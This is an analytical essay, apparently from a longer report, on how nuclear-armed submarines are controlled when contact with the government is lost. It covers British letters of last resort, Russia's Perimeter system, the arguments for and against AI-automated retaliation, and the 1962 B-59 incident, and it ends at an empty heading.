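In peacetime the missiles have no targets loaded and the boat is at several days' notice to fire, although it carries the information needed to launch. Staff ashore test the chain on every patrol with drill orders, which use separate encryption so that nobody can confuse them with real ones. Some drills run all the way to a simulated launch. Gower claims that in more than 50 years the system never failed to deliver a test order when required. Outsiders can't check this, and he concedes that nobody can rehearse the whole system under the most demanding conditions, those after a nuclear attack on Britain.

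### The letters of last resort

After a briefing from Cabinet Office staff, each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the captain of every missile submarine, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and its means of sending orders. Only the prime minister knows their contents. The letters are identical, according to Forces News, and each is kept in a safe inside another safe.

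The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* lists the instructions that a prime minister is thought to choose from: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgment, place yourself under American command if the US Navy still exists, or go to Australia. This list is widely repeated but poorly documented. Pashby's *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, published around the time Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer, reported that the defence ministry had no information on the options when it received a freedom-of-information request. This does not disprove the list, because the Cabinet Office gives the briefing and is more likely to hold any papers.

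Naval Gazing (2026), a naval history blog, notes that Jim Callaghan, in office from 1976 to 1979, is the only British prime minister to have given any insight into the letters of last resort he wrote. He hinted in an interview that he would have ordered retaliation.

These instructions give the captain very different amounts of control. An instruction to retaliate is an order given in advance, and the captain must confirm that the situation it covers has occurred. An instruction to use his own judgment delegates the decision in advance, leaving one officer to decide whether to kill perhaps millions of people on behalf of a government that no longer exists.

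The captain must first decide whether to open the letter. Gower says this requires a complex process with many stages that takes a considerable time. The stages are secret, but they presumably include ruling out a temporary loss of contact.

The government can also change during a patrol, so a captain might open a letter from someone who had left office months earlier, according to Naval Gazing.

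Thin Pinstriped Line (2024), a British defence blog, argues that the letters are far less important than people assume. Gower's case for them partly supports this. In that account, the letters help deter a surprise attack because an enemy cannot rule out that the prime minister has ordered retaliation, whatever the letter says. This depends on keeping the letter secret every day. Its text matters only if deterrence has failed, when the captain has no other guidance.

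### Russia and Perimeter

Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2019), a control centre in Moscow manages the use of all strategic nuclear weapons, including those on submarines, once the highest leadership has decided. There is no comparably reliable public account of what locks, if any, Russian missile submarines carry. The BBC investigation counted Russia among the states with safeguards against a rogue launch, but its published summary does not describe Russia's safeguards.

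Early Soviet practice on land is only a rough guide to submarine procedures. In the 1960s, according to Podvig (2025), specialist units would install the warhead on a missile and hand the armed weapon to the missile crew. The General Staff would then have sent any launch order over the general-purpose military communication system. The Soviet Union later built far more elaborate arrangements.

Perimeter, often called Dead Hand in the West, is the best-known system meant to get a launch order out even if an attack has killed the leaders or cut them off. Nikita Khrushchev spoke in 1959 of rockets that would fire automatically. Soviet engineers first tested Perimeter in 1984, and it entered service in 1985, according to a *Wired* interview with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces, summarised in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being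 Upgraded*. In 2011 the commander of Russia's rocket forces said publicly that the system still existed and was on duty.

Most accounts agree on roughly how Perimeter works. Military officials switch it on during a crisis. Ground sensors then monitor for signs of a nuclear attack, and the system checks whether links to the top commanders still work. If there are signs of an attack and the links are broken, rockets can take off and transmit launch orders to the missile forces below. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* compares these rockets with the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a set of American missiles that carried radio transmitters for the same purpose.

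Experts disagree about whether anyone has to approve the launch of the command rockets. For years many described Perimeter as entirely automatic. RAND, an American research organisation, calls it an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. RAND's analysts treat a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war. According to Yarynich, the signals only give officers in a protected bunker the authority to decide whether to launch.

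These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the officers in the bunker are not national leaders. A launch could proceed without those leaders and still require a person. Yarynich's version deserves more weight because he had served in the forces that operated the system, while most Western writers had to infer how it worked. But he described a Soviet design, and outsiders cannot tell whether Russia has since changed the officers' role.

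If Yarynich was right, the system still requires two human decisions, because officials must switch it on and the officers in the bunker must decide to use it. Between those decisions, the system uses sensors to detect whether the country's leaders can still give orders. Britain leaves that judgment to the submarine's captain, who has time to run through a long list of checks, while the officers in the bunker might have only minutes to make their decision.

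It is less clear what Perimeter means for submarines, because most public accounts concern missiles on land. A command rocket transmits only while it is in flight, and a submarine with no antenna near the surface would probably miss it unless another station repeated the order. A crew that did receive the order might be unable to tell whether it came from the president or from an officer in the bunker. The crew would still take part in the launch, but possibly nobody with launch authority would have chosen it. (Some writers also suggest a tie between Perimeter and Poseidon, Russia's uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle.)

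### The other six nuclear states

There is strong evidence that in France the president gives the order and the chief of the defence staff is responsible, under published regulations, for carrying it out. The BBC investigation listed France among the states with safeguards against a rogue launch but did not support the claim. France has not published what its submarine crews should do after a lasting loss of contact.

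China's government has said that its nuclear forces act on the orders of the Central Military Commission, the party body chaired by Xi Jinping. The government has said nothing comparable about locks aboard its missile submarines or about crews that lose contact.

India announced in 2003 that only a political council under the prime minister could authorise nuclear use. It also said that it had approved alternative chains of command for retaliation "in all eventualities", which would include the loss of its leadership. The announcement predates India's missile submarines, and India did not specify whether a submarine captain belongs to any of those chains.

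Pakistan places nuclear decisions under its National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs. It tested a cruise missile from an underwater platform in 2017, but there is no good public evidence on how it would control such missiles at sea. Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons. Analysts widely believe its submarines could carry them, but any account of who could fire them is inference.

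North Korea's 2022 nuclear law is unusually explicit. It gives Kim Jong Un sole command and provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The practical meaning of "automatically" is uncertain. It could describe a machine, or officers with orders to carry out a plan that Kim approved beforehand. There is also no good evidence that North Korea keeps nuclear-armed submarines on patrol.

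### Nuclear cruise missiles on attack submarines

The procedures described so far mainly concern submarines whose only job is to hide and wait. The United States also plans to put nuclear weapons back on attack submarines, which have many other jobs.

In the mid-1980s, the Navy first deployed a nuclear Tomahawk cruise missile, with a range of about 2,500 kilometres, on surface ships and attack submarines. The Navy withdrew these missiles by mid-1992 and finished retiring them in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025). The first Trump administration proposed a successor, SLCM-N, in 2018. The Biden administration tried to cancel it, but Congress kept funding it and required the Pentagon to bring it into initial operation by 30 September 2034.

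Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, then director of the Navy's strategic weapons programmes, told Congress in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (Wolfe, 2026) that SLCM-N had passed its first major acquisition milestone in December 2025, four months early. He said the Navy was also on track to deliver a limited number of missiles by 30 September 2032, the deadline set by Congress.

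In July the Government Accountability Office said the submarine-launched nuclear cruise missile was still in early development (Exchange Monitor, 2026). On 24 November Raytheon announced an agreement with the U.S. Navy to move its version from early concept work into focused development and prepare for prototype demonstrations (Satam, 2026). The White House left the missile out of its 2027 budget request, but the head of the agency responsible for American warheads said money from an earlier law is keeping the work going (Williams, Defense Daily).

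The Navy intends to put SLCM-N on Virginia-class submarines. In August 2026 it reclassified 19 planned boats of this class as guided-missile submarines, for the stated reason that each will have room for 28 extra conventional Tomahawks (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy is reclassifying 19 Virginia-class submarines to reflect increased attack capabilities*). This doesn't show that those 19 will be the ones to carry nuclear missiles.

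Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Wolfe had earlier told Congress the programme's greatest risk was fitting the missile to submarines not designed to carry nuclear weapons. Training the fleet would also be hard. The Biden administration had objected that nuclear missiles would take space from conventional ones and add to the burdens of training, maintenance and operations.

Launch authority would stay with the president. Wolfe says the Navy is developing a nuclear fire control system that meets the safety and security requirements, but he does not say whether it will use a locked key, a code for each missile or something else. The Navy has published nothing about what a crew should do with these missiles after a lasting loss of contact.

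Temporary loss of contact may be the more common problem. A president who wanted to use SLCM-N in a regional war would need the boat to check the shore broadcast often, and on Patton's scale the captain would have to give up some speed and depth to do so. The crew might also have to fight while carrying nuclear weapons, as the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 nearly did in 1962. An enemy who saw a cruise missile leave the water could not easily tell whether its warhead was nuclear.

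On the other hand, losing contact with an attack submarine carrying SLCM-N would be less serious than losing contact with a ballistic missile submarine. Wolfe presents SLCM-N as an extra option for responding to limited nuclear use, and the ballistic missile submarines would still provide assured retaliation. There is therefore a stronger case for a strict lock that prevents an attack submarine's crew from firing without a code from outside.

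### Which error each arrangement risks

| Arrangement | Unauthorised launch | Failure to retaliate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US missile submarines before October 1997 | Possible if enough of the crew cooperated | Likely without an order, if the crew obeyed the rules | Good on procedure |
| US missile submarines since then | Harder, because the captain's key is in a safe | Likely without an order, even if the crew wanted to fire | Good on the safe; instructions for lasting loss are secret |
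| Britain | Depends on the crew, since no outside code is needed | Unlikely, unless the letter forbids retaliation | Good on locks; the letters are secret |
| Russia, with Perimeter | Sensors or officers might mistake an accident for an attack | Less likely on land; uncertain for a deep submarine | Mixed |
| France | Probably hard, if the reported safeguards exist | Unknown | Strong on authority, weak on the rest |
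| China | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| India | Unknown | Official alternative chains of command reduce the risk | Strong on authority, weak on submarines |
| Pakistan and Israel | Unknown | Unknown | Very weak |
| North Korea | A mistaken report of an attack could set off the planned strike | Unlikely on paper | Strong on the law, weak on practice |
| Planned US nuclear cruise missile | Depends on a lock that the Navy has not described | Likely for a boat out of contact, but other forces remain | Plans only |

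The United States and Britain use the same missile and have both kept submarines on patrol for more than half a century, yet they chose opposite risks, probably in part because their forces differ in size. The American Navy's 14 missile submarines carry about 70 percent of the country's deployed warheads, but bombers and land-based missiles would remain if one boat never received its order. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol and no other nuclear weapons. If a lock kept that boat from firing after an attack, Britain could not retaliate, so its governments have preferred to trust the captain and crew.

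## Arguments about delegating decisions before contact is lost

Britain prepares for a lasting loss of contact by giving the submarine's captain a letter of instructions, while the designers of Perimeter assigned part of the launch decision to sensors. Software could now take over more of that decision, but whether it should do so depends first on how much anyone can infer from a loss of contact.

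### What silence is worth as evidence

Suppose a crew stops receiving messages and wants to know whether somebody has attacked the country. All the numbers here are invented. Before the silence, the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000. An attack would cut the boat off 90% of the time. Ordinary causes, such as a broken antenna or a transmitter under repair, would cut it off 2% of the time anyway. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives:

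P(attack | silence) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.043

So when a submarine loses contact, the chance that there has been an attack is still only about 4%. Loss of contact is 45 times more likely after an attack than without one, but attacks are so rare that ordinary faults cause most losses of contact. Out of 100,000 such situations, 100 would involve an attack, and 90 of those attacks would cut off the boat. Contact would also be lost in 1,998 situations without an attack.

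The crew then finds that civilian radio stations have gone quiet too. Suppose this happens in 90% of attacks and 0.1% of the time otherwise. If the two signs are independent, both appear in 81 of the 90 silences that follow an attack and in about 2 of the 1,998 silences with other causes. The probability of an attack rises to about 98%.

But the boat may receive both kinds of signal through the same antenna. If a faulty antenna causes half of the 1,998 silences that occur without an attack, both signs will appear in about 999 of them. The crew observes the same things in both versions, but here the second sign is only 1.8 times as likely under attack as without one, so the probability of an attack stays near 8%.

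The rule "act if two signs agree" therefore omits the most important fact, whether one fault could produce both signs. Repeated checks increase the risk of a false trigger. Even if the signs were independent, both would appear by accident about once in 50,000 checks. A program that checked once a day for 30 years would have roughly a 20% chance of at least one false trigger, treating each day as independent. With the shared antenna, a false trigger would occur about once every 100 days.

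The result also depends on what was happening before the silence. In a grave crisis, the crew might put the chance of an attack at 5%, and silence would raise it to about 70%. But captains take evasive action more often in a crisis, and enemies may jam signals. If that raises the rate of silence without an attack from 2% to 20%, the chance of an attack after silence falls to about 19%. A program with fixed peacetime figures would misjudge that chance.

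Waiting helps because most ordinary faults are temporary. If an innocent silence lasted a full week in only one of 10,000 situations, a week of silence would raise the original 1-in-1,000 chance to about 90%. A hidden submarine can usually wait that long. Waiting does not rule out a lasting fault, so someone also has to check the antenna.

Even if the crew were certain that an attack had occurred, they would not know who attacked, whether any leader with launch authority survived, or what that leader would want.

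### The case for automated retaliation

The best-known American argument for automation is about speed. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) noted that Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. They warned that a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes for the president to learn of the attack, choose a response and get the order out. An enemy who believed that no president could do this in time might be tempted to strike.

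Under one proposal, the president would choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, pick the approved response that fitted it and direct the forces to carry it out.

They weighed three alternatives: building forces that could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, striking first on warning of an attack, and placing weapons so close to the enemy that both sides had equally little time to react. They thought each had serious drawbacks but conceded that AI was "no panacea".

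Their War on the Rocks article five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, described the design in more detail. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and remind the president of the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest choice and authorise the response. A president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the enemy about the change. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree on any assessment before passing it on, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

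The argument is partly persuasive. Lowther and McGiffin point out that a president today might have less than ten minutes to decide, without ever having practised the decision in an exercise. Choices made calmly over several days would probably be better. But manual mode already provides that benefit, and making presidents practise would too. Automatic mode adds only the ability to retaliate when the president cannot answer in time.

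The argument from speed is weak for submarines. A first strike would not destroy missiles that the enemy cannot find, so the president need not fire them within six minutes. The boats are already an example of the paper's first alternative, a force that can absorb an attack. However, the country could lose the president, the successors and the transmitters in those minutes. An automated system ashore could help by sending an order before they were gone, but the crew would then be obeying a choice that the president had made months earlier about a hypothetical attack.

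Putting such a system aboard the submarine would be much worse. Lowther and McGiffin rely on the American practice of confirming a launch with two kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and long-range radar. A submarine that has lost contact receives data from neither. Its software would have only the loss of contact and whatever the boat's own sonar and antennas picked up as evidence, which is roughly the situation in the 4% example.

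### Replies to the proposal

In *Strangelove redux*, a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) treated Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 article as a plan to give AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin later insisted that their design gives AI no decision-making authority, because the president has already decided. The president would have decided how to respond to a given attack, but the software would decide whether that attack was happening, so a false alarm could trigger the response meant for a real one.

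Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, centres his reply on false alarms. His article appeared in the April–May 2026 issue of *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, and the Russian-language outlet RTVI summarised it at length. Orlando accepts that a dead hand has one real advantage, which is that retaliation would be certain to go ahead even if part of the command system failed. He objects that people have prevented disasters by going against their instruments and instructions.

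On 5 October 1960, a radar station in Greenland reported a 99.9% probability of a Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up its own signals bouncing off the Moon, which was rising over Norway. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, and he did not report an attack to his superiors.

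These cases are stronger evidence against some designs than others. Radar and infrared satellites would seldom make the same mistake, since the Moon does not leave a rocket's exhaust trail for the satellites to detect. Several algorithms reading data from one satellite are a weaker safeguard, because an error in that data could affect them all. Automatic mode also handles unforeseen situations poorly, because it selects the closest match among the president's scenarios even when none of them applies.

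Petrov's reasoning, that a report of five missiles should be treated with suspicion, would be easy to program now, but it would have been hard to think of before that night. It is also hard to know how much general confidence in people these stories justify, because if an officer had made the wrong decision, there might be nobody left to write about it.

Orlando also argues that AI handles unfamiliar situations badly, and RTVI's summary gives CAPTCHA tests and ChatGPT-4's inability to explain its thinking as examples. Those examples are dated, and any argument from a particular model's weaknesses will need revising as models improve. The lack of evidence about nuclear war is a more lasting problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there are no data from nuclear wars to train on. Developers would have to use simulations, whose accuracy nobody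 could check against a real nuclear war. Lowther and McGiffin also wrote that nuclear conflict offers no equivalent to the repeated games a program plays to learn Go.

Older, rule-based software avoids the training problem. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that such programs are consistent and repeatable, whereas the decisions of neural networks, which learn patterns from data, are hard to explain or reproduce. But a rule-based program will also make the same mistake every time it encounters a case its programmers overlooked.

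Orlando ends by conceding that no state can be sure its rivals will honour a ban on automated launch, and that an attacker may be less likely to strike if it suspects that retaliation is automatic and no human conscience could prevent it. He compares this to the "madman theory", the idea that a leader gains by seeming capable of anything. But if the suspicion is what deters, a government can benefit without building an automated launch system, much as Britain benefits from letters of last resort that an enemy cannot read. Seeking that benefit would be risky. Shanahan warns that the mere belief that a state is reducing human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilising.

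### Fear as a motive

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that states accept riskier kinds of automation when they fear for their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (their second-strike capability).

The less a government trusts its nuclear forces to retaliate successfully, the more it could gain from automating them. A government that expects retaliation to succeed 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, while one that expects 40% could gain as many as 60. If automation adds the same risk of an accidental launch for both, only the less confident government may think that risk worth taking. Horowitz and his co-authors add that a ruler who fears a coup might automate nuclear forces so that only a few trusted people control them.

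Horowitz returned to the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He suggested that North Korea or even Pakistan might find automation relatively tempting, and that confidence in existing forces may help explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for it. He acknowledged that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability.

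The history only partly fits the theory. Soviet leaders feared an attack that would kill them, and they built Perimeter. But Britain, which normally has one submarine on patrol and no other nuclear forces, entrusted the decision to a naval officer. Fear seems to push governments to decide in advance what a cut-off force may do, but it doesn't determine whether they rely on a person or a program. Horowitz points out that leaders also dislike limiting their own options, so a frightened government may prefer to buy more submarines.

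### Whether AI could find the submarines

Shanahan says AI that could reliably locate submerged missile submarines would be especially destabilising, because a state that expected to lose its boats would have more reason to fire first in a crisis.

AI could help navies find and track submarines. Navies could place sensors in narrow waters that submarines must cross, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and use software to pick out a passing boat. An uncrewed craft might then follow it out to sea. Software could also suggest where to search, or follow a faint contact better than a human operator. Horowitz describes an American project, Task Force Ocean, that sought to build ocean datasets and train software to outperform people at tracking.

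Each step is difficult. A sensor in a narrow passage reveals where a boat was, but a day later, at 5 knots, the boat could be anywhere within 222 kilometres, an area of about 155,000 square kilometres, which is larger than England. To keep track of the boat, an uncrewed craft would need to be quiet and have enough power to follow it for weeks. Horowitz doubts that small craft can do this, and thinks a sensor network would have to be so large that it would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

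The hunter has the same communication problem as the submarine. It may lose the submarine if it rises to transmit, and the submarine may hear it if it sends sound through the water.

A disarming attack would also have to find every boat at the same time. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of knowing where each submarine is, independently of the others. The chance of locating all of them at once is about 26% for six boats and 80% for one. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recommends judging AI's risks within a country's whole nuclear posture. Detection illustrates why, since the same tracking software would threaten Britain, which has fewer boats at sea, much more than the United States.

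A government may fear that an enemy can track its submarines even before the technology exists, though, and it cannot ask crews keeping radio silence whether they are being followed. Captains who share the suspicion may run deep and fast more often and miss more messages. Silences with harmless causes would then become more common, so silence would be weaker evidence of an attack at a time when the government was more tempted to act on it.

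### Control exercised in advance

A government can keep some control over a craft it cannot reach by limiting beforehand what the craft may do. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons, through which commanders would authorise future actions and accept responsibility for them. Devitt models it on the advance care directives that patients write to tell doctors how to treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves.

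Before anyone signed, commanders would study the system in simulations, exercises and trials until they understood how it behaved. Almost nothing happens for weeks on a slow undersea mission, so Devitt suggests speeding up the simulation to hold people's attention as they experience the machine's choices. Commanders would then have judged many of its decisions before it made any of them at sea. Devitt offers a method but does not specify the legal limits that a particular weapon would need.

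Consider an invented example, an uncrewed craft with a conventional torpedo that waits for enemy submarines during a war.

| Part of the directive | Instruction | A case it handles |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay within a 40-kilometre square in international waters | A current carries the craft towards a neutral coast, so it turns back |
| Targets | Fire only at one class of enemy submarine, identified by its sound | A trawler passes, and the craft holds fire |
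| Time | Disarm ten days after release | A ceasefire begins on day six without the craft receiving word, so the danger lasts four more days instead of months |
| Stopping | Disarm if the position error exceeds 2 kilometres or a recall signal arrives | The navigation system drifts, and the craft disarms |

On day eight, a submarine of the listed class crosses the square. Its captain has surrendered by radio and is heading on the surface for a port chosen by the other side. The craft carrying out the directive is submerged and has not received this news. The area, the sound and the date all satisfy the directive, so it fires and kills sailors who have surrendered.

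The planners could have forbidden attacks on surfaced submarines, and after this they surely would. But a craft can only test the conditions that somebody thought to write down, and the next surprise might be a neutral navy that has bought the same class of boat. Smaller areas and shorter missions make surprises less likely, but they also mean missing more real targets.

A directive must also specify what the machine does when it receives no signal. Lowther and McGiffin trace the dead man's switch to electric trams, where it was a safety device in case the driver collapsed. They contrast it with a system on early B-52 bombers that would detonate the nuclear weapons if the crew was incapacitated and the aircraft fell below a set altitude. The craft in the example works like the tram switch, since it disarms when time runs out, while a dead hand works like the bomber system. If the silence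 has a harmless cause, the craft abandons its mission unnecessarily, but a dead hand could start a nuclear war.

The medical comparison has limits. A doctor can see that a patient is unconscious, whereas on a cut-off craft the leaders' inability to speak has to be inferred from silence. A patient's directive also mostly concerns the patient's own body, while a directive for a weapon concerns other people's. Finally, a doctor can notice that the written instructions do not fit the case, as can a submarine captain with a letter of last resort, but an uncrewed craft has nobody aboard to do so.

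### What a crew adds

If messages stop, a crew can investigate by trying another antenna, coming shallow, repairing a receiver or listening to civilian stations. Software could do some of this and might diagnose a fault faster. But a crew can also think of a test that isn't in the procedure, which would have helped the craft in the example.

A crew can also refuse an order that makes no sense. This protects against a mistaken launch, but it weakens deterrence a little, because an enemy may hope that the crew will refuse a genuine order too. Supporters of automation favor it partly because it would leave an enemy no such hope.

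Stronger claims for human judgment are harder to assess. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that AI cannot reliably complement human judgment in command, let alone replace it. Shanahan lists causal reasoning, common sense and moral judgment among the qualities that machines cannot replicate. These claims are partly predictions about technology and may turn out to be wrong. There would still be a case for a crew, because even if a program reasoned as well as an officer, nobody could test it in a nuclear war beforehand, and identical copies on several boats might all make the same mistake at the same time.

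Officers make mistakes too, especially when they are tired, bored or badly informed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), which interviewed 32 experts, raised the concern that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI and other technologies can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. An officer who sees only a program's conclusion will usually be wrong when the program is wrong. To catch its errors, the officer needs the original sonar or radio data, a separate way to check that data and enough time to do it.

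## What crews did when contact or information failed

The best-known case of a cut-off crew that may have come close to using a nuclear weapon is that of the Soviet submarine B-59 in October 1962. Its officers could not reach Moscow and had to work out whether a war had started while American warships set off explosives around them. They had a nuclear torpedo aboard. B-59 was a diesel-electric attack submarine that its pursuers had already found, so it was in a much worse position than a missile submarine on patrol.

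Bad information has also caused more ordinary trouble. Two American attack submarines hit underwater mountains, a British missile submarine collided with a French one, and in 2026 a chatbot's mistake nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship. In each case, software might have caught the error or repeated it.

### B-59 under pursuit

Four diesel submarines left northern Russia for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each with one nuclear torpedo, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Valentin Savitsky commanded one of them, B-59. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the four boats' brigade, was also aboard B-59.

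Two men who made the voyage left the fullest accounts of it. *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* is Arkhipov's account to a Moscow conference in 1997. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* is the account Orlov gave to a Russian journalist. During the voyage, Orlov was 25 and led the team that intercepted foreign radio signals.

President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba on 22 October. The next day Moscow told the submarines to take up positions, stay hidden and expect American provocations. After that, by Arkhipov's account, contact with headquarters was unreliable, and the crews followed the crisis through fragments of American public radio. They gathered that the situation was tense, but learned how close war had been only when they got home and an admiral told them he had not expected them back alive.

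A diesel submarine runs on batteries under water and has to come up to recharge them. In a tactic the US Navy called "hunt to exhaustion", ships and aircraft kept a submarine down until its batteries ran out. They also dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes repeated rounds of these on 27 October. Orlov compared the experience to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. The United States had issued a notice explaining its surfacing signals, but neither Arkhipov nor Orlov mentions that the crew knew of it.

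The sea was above 30°C. Arkhipov recalled temperatures of 50°C inside the boat and up to 65°C in the diesel and sonar compartments, carbon dioxide at several times the normal level, and little drinking water. Men fainted, recovered and went back to work. Orlov said the batteries were nearly flat and only the emergency lights were on.

### What the orders allowed

Arkhipov quoted the instruction that allowed the captain to use conventional weapons if the navy's commander-in-chief ordered it or if the submarine came under armed attack. Arkhipov did not mention the nuclear torpedo, and throughout his talk he avoided the word "nuclear" except when quoting a newspaper headline that had angered him.

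A different rule for the torpedo appears in material from a 2002 conference in Havana, which Daily Kos (2003) reposted from the National Security Archive. It allowed the crew to use the torpedo if depth charges or gunfire had made a hole in the hull. This rule would have delegated the decision to the crew in advance, and a crew under attack might easily think the condition had been met. Russia has not declassified its documents on the operation, so outsiders cannot check the wording.

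Savitsky probably could not have fired alone. Svetlana Savranskaya, who has researched the case for the National Security Archive, says two other officers would have had to confirm his order. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* names them as Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer. Orlov says only that Savitsky consulted the two men, which could mean a formal vote or a hurried conversation.

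### Two versions of the order

In Orlov's version, Savitsky lost his temper while B-59 was still submerged. After about four hours of explosions, something stronger than the earlier charges shook the boat. Savitsky, who had failed to reach the General Staff, summoned the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready, shouting, "Maybe the war has already started up there". Then he got control of himself, talked to Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

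The other version takes place on the surface that night. Arkhipov said American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, the small raised structure where he and Savitsky were standing. One blinded everyone on the bridge with its searchlights a few seconds before it opened fire. Arkhipov told his audience, as a hypothetical, that the captain could have dived at once, believed he was under attack and gone to war.

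Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, told Savranskaya in 2012 that much of it did happen. By his account, Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

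| Account | Where the teller was | When Savitsky reacted | What stopped him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Aboard, with the radio-intercept team | Submerged, before surfacing | His own restraint, then a talk with two officers |
| Arkhipov | On the conning tower | On the surface, and only as a possibility | He could see again, and the aircraft was firing past the boat |
| Ketov | Aboard another submarine | On the surface, under the searchlights | A blocked stairway, and Arkhipov calling him back |

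The historian Serhii Plokhy also sets the crisis on the surface. In his reconstruction, an American aircraft dropped flares to light the scene for its cameras, Savitsky mistook this for an attack, and Arkhipov cancelled the order when he saw the Americans signal an apology. Gary Slaughter, an ensign aboard the destroyer USS Cony, sent the signal. Peace News adds that B-59 closed its torpedo tube doors after the exchange. If so, someone had opened them earlier. That is hard to reconcile with Ketov's claim that the order went no further than the tower, unless the tubes held conventional torpedoes.

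There may have been two episodes, one under water and one on the surface. George Mason University puts the order to prepare the torpedo at 5 p.m., and American deck logs show that B-59 surfaced in the evening. Peace News argues that the accounts need not conflict, since Orlov and two other officers aboard, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, all say Savitsky gave the order while the submarine was under water. But the National Security Archive cites Leonenko and Mikhailov in support of the surface version, though neither was on the tower.

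No document from 1962 settles what happened on B-59. The commanders' own report, drafted that December for the leadership in Moscow, does not mention any incident on the submarine. The story came out in a 1995 newspaper article based on interviews with Orlov, after the captain, Savitsky, had died. Arkhipov saw the article as part of a plot to destroy the Soviet armed forces, so he had a motive to make Savitsky look calm. He also left out his own part in the affair, though it would have flattered him.

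The historian Sergey Radchenko doubts the dramatic version. In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas), he calls the evidence contradictory oral history and quotes another historian's view that the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small". He also argues that nobody can calculate the probability of something that did not happen.

It seems fairly certain that the captain thought war might have begun and gave, or started to give, an order to ready the torpedo. How close he came to firing is much less certain. Orlov and Ketov agree only that he reconsidered, and the torpedo officer received an order in only one of their accounts.

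### What a program would have needed to know

The reported rule allowed the torpedo's use if the hull had a hole in it. A program applying that rule would have needed a way to detect a hole. Arkhipov mentions that worn seals were already letting water into the compartments. If the program had treated explosions beside the hull and rising water inside it as proof of an attack, both conditions could have been met when no one had tried to sink the boat.

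An "armed attack" is even harder to define. Arkhipov counted 12 low passes and more than 300 shells. Software that detected gunfire a few metres away would have mistaken it for an attack unless it also tracked where the shells landed and inferred from the repeated misses at close range that they were deliberate.

People ashore knew the two most useful facts, that there was no war and that the charges were a signal. A message of a few dozen characters could have conveyed both, but B-59 could not count on receiving one. An autonomous program would have lacked the same facts as the crew, although it might have estimated the probability of war more sensibly than an exhausted man did in a rage.

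Anger in the fifty-degree heat would not have affected software's decisions, and a rule requiring an order from Moscow would have stopped it from firing the torpedo while the submarine was out of contact. A permissive action link would have had the same effect without any judgment at all. B-59 is therefore better evidence for holding fire by default than for trusting human judgment, because one man's judgment nearly led to a launch, even though another man is credited with stopping him.

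It does show the value of having a second officer. Arkhipov knew little more than Savitsky about the world outside, but in Ketov's version he stayed on the tower a few seconds longer and saw something Savitsky had missed. If a program had missed it, a second copy using the same camera would have missed it too.

B-59 had to surface to recharge its batteries, so it could not stay hidden until contact was restored, as a ballistic missile submarine can. Its captain may have believed he had only minutes to use his weapons or lose them. The case applies more directly to an attack submarine carrying nuclear cruise missiles than to a ballistic missile submarine.

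### Two mountains

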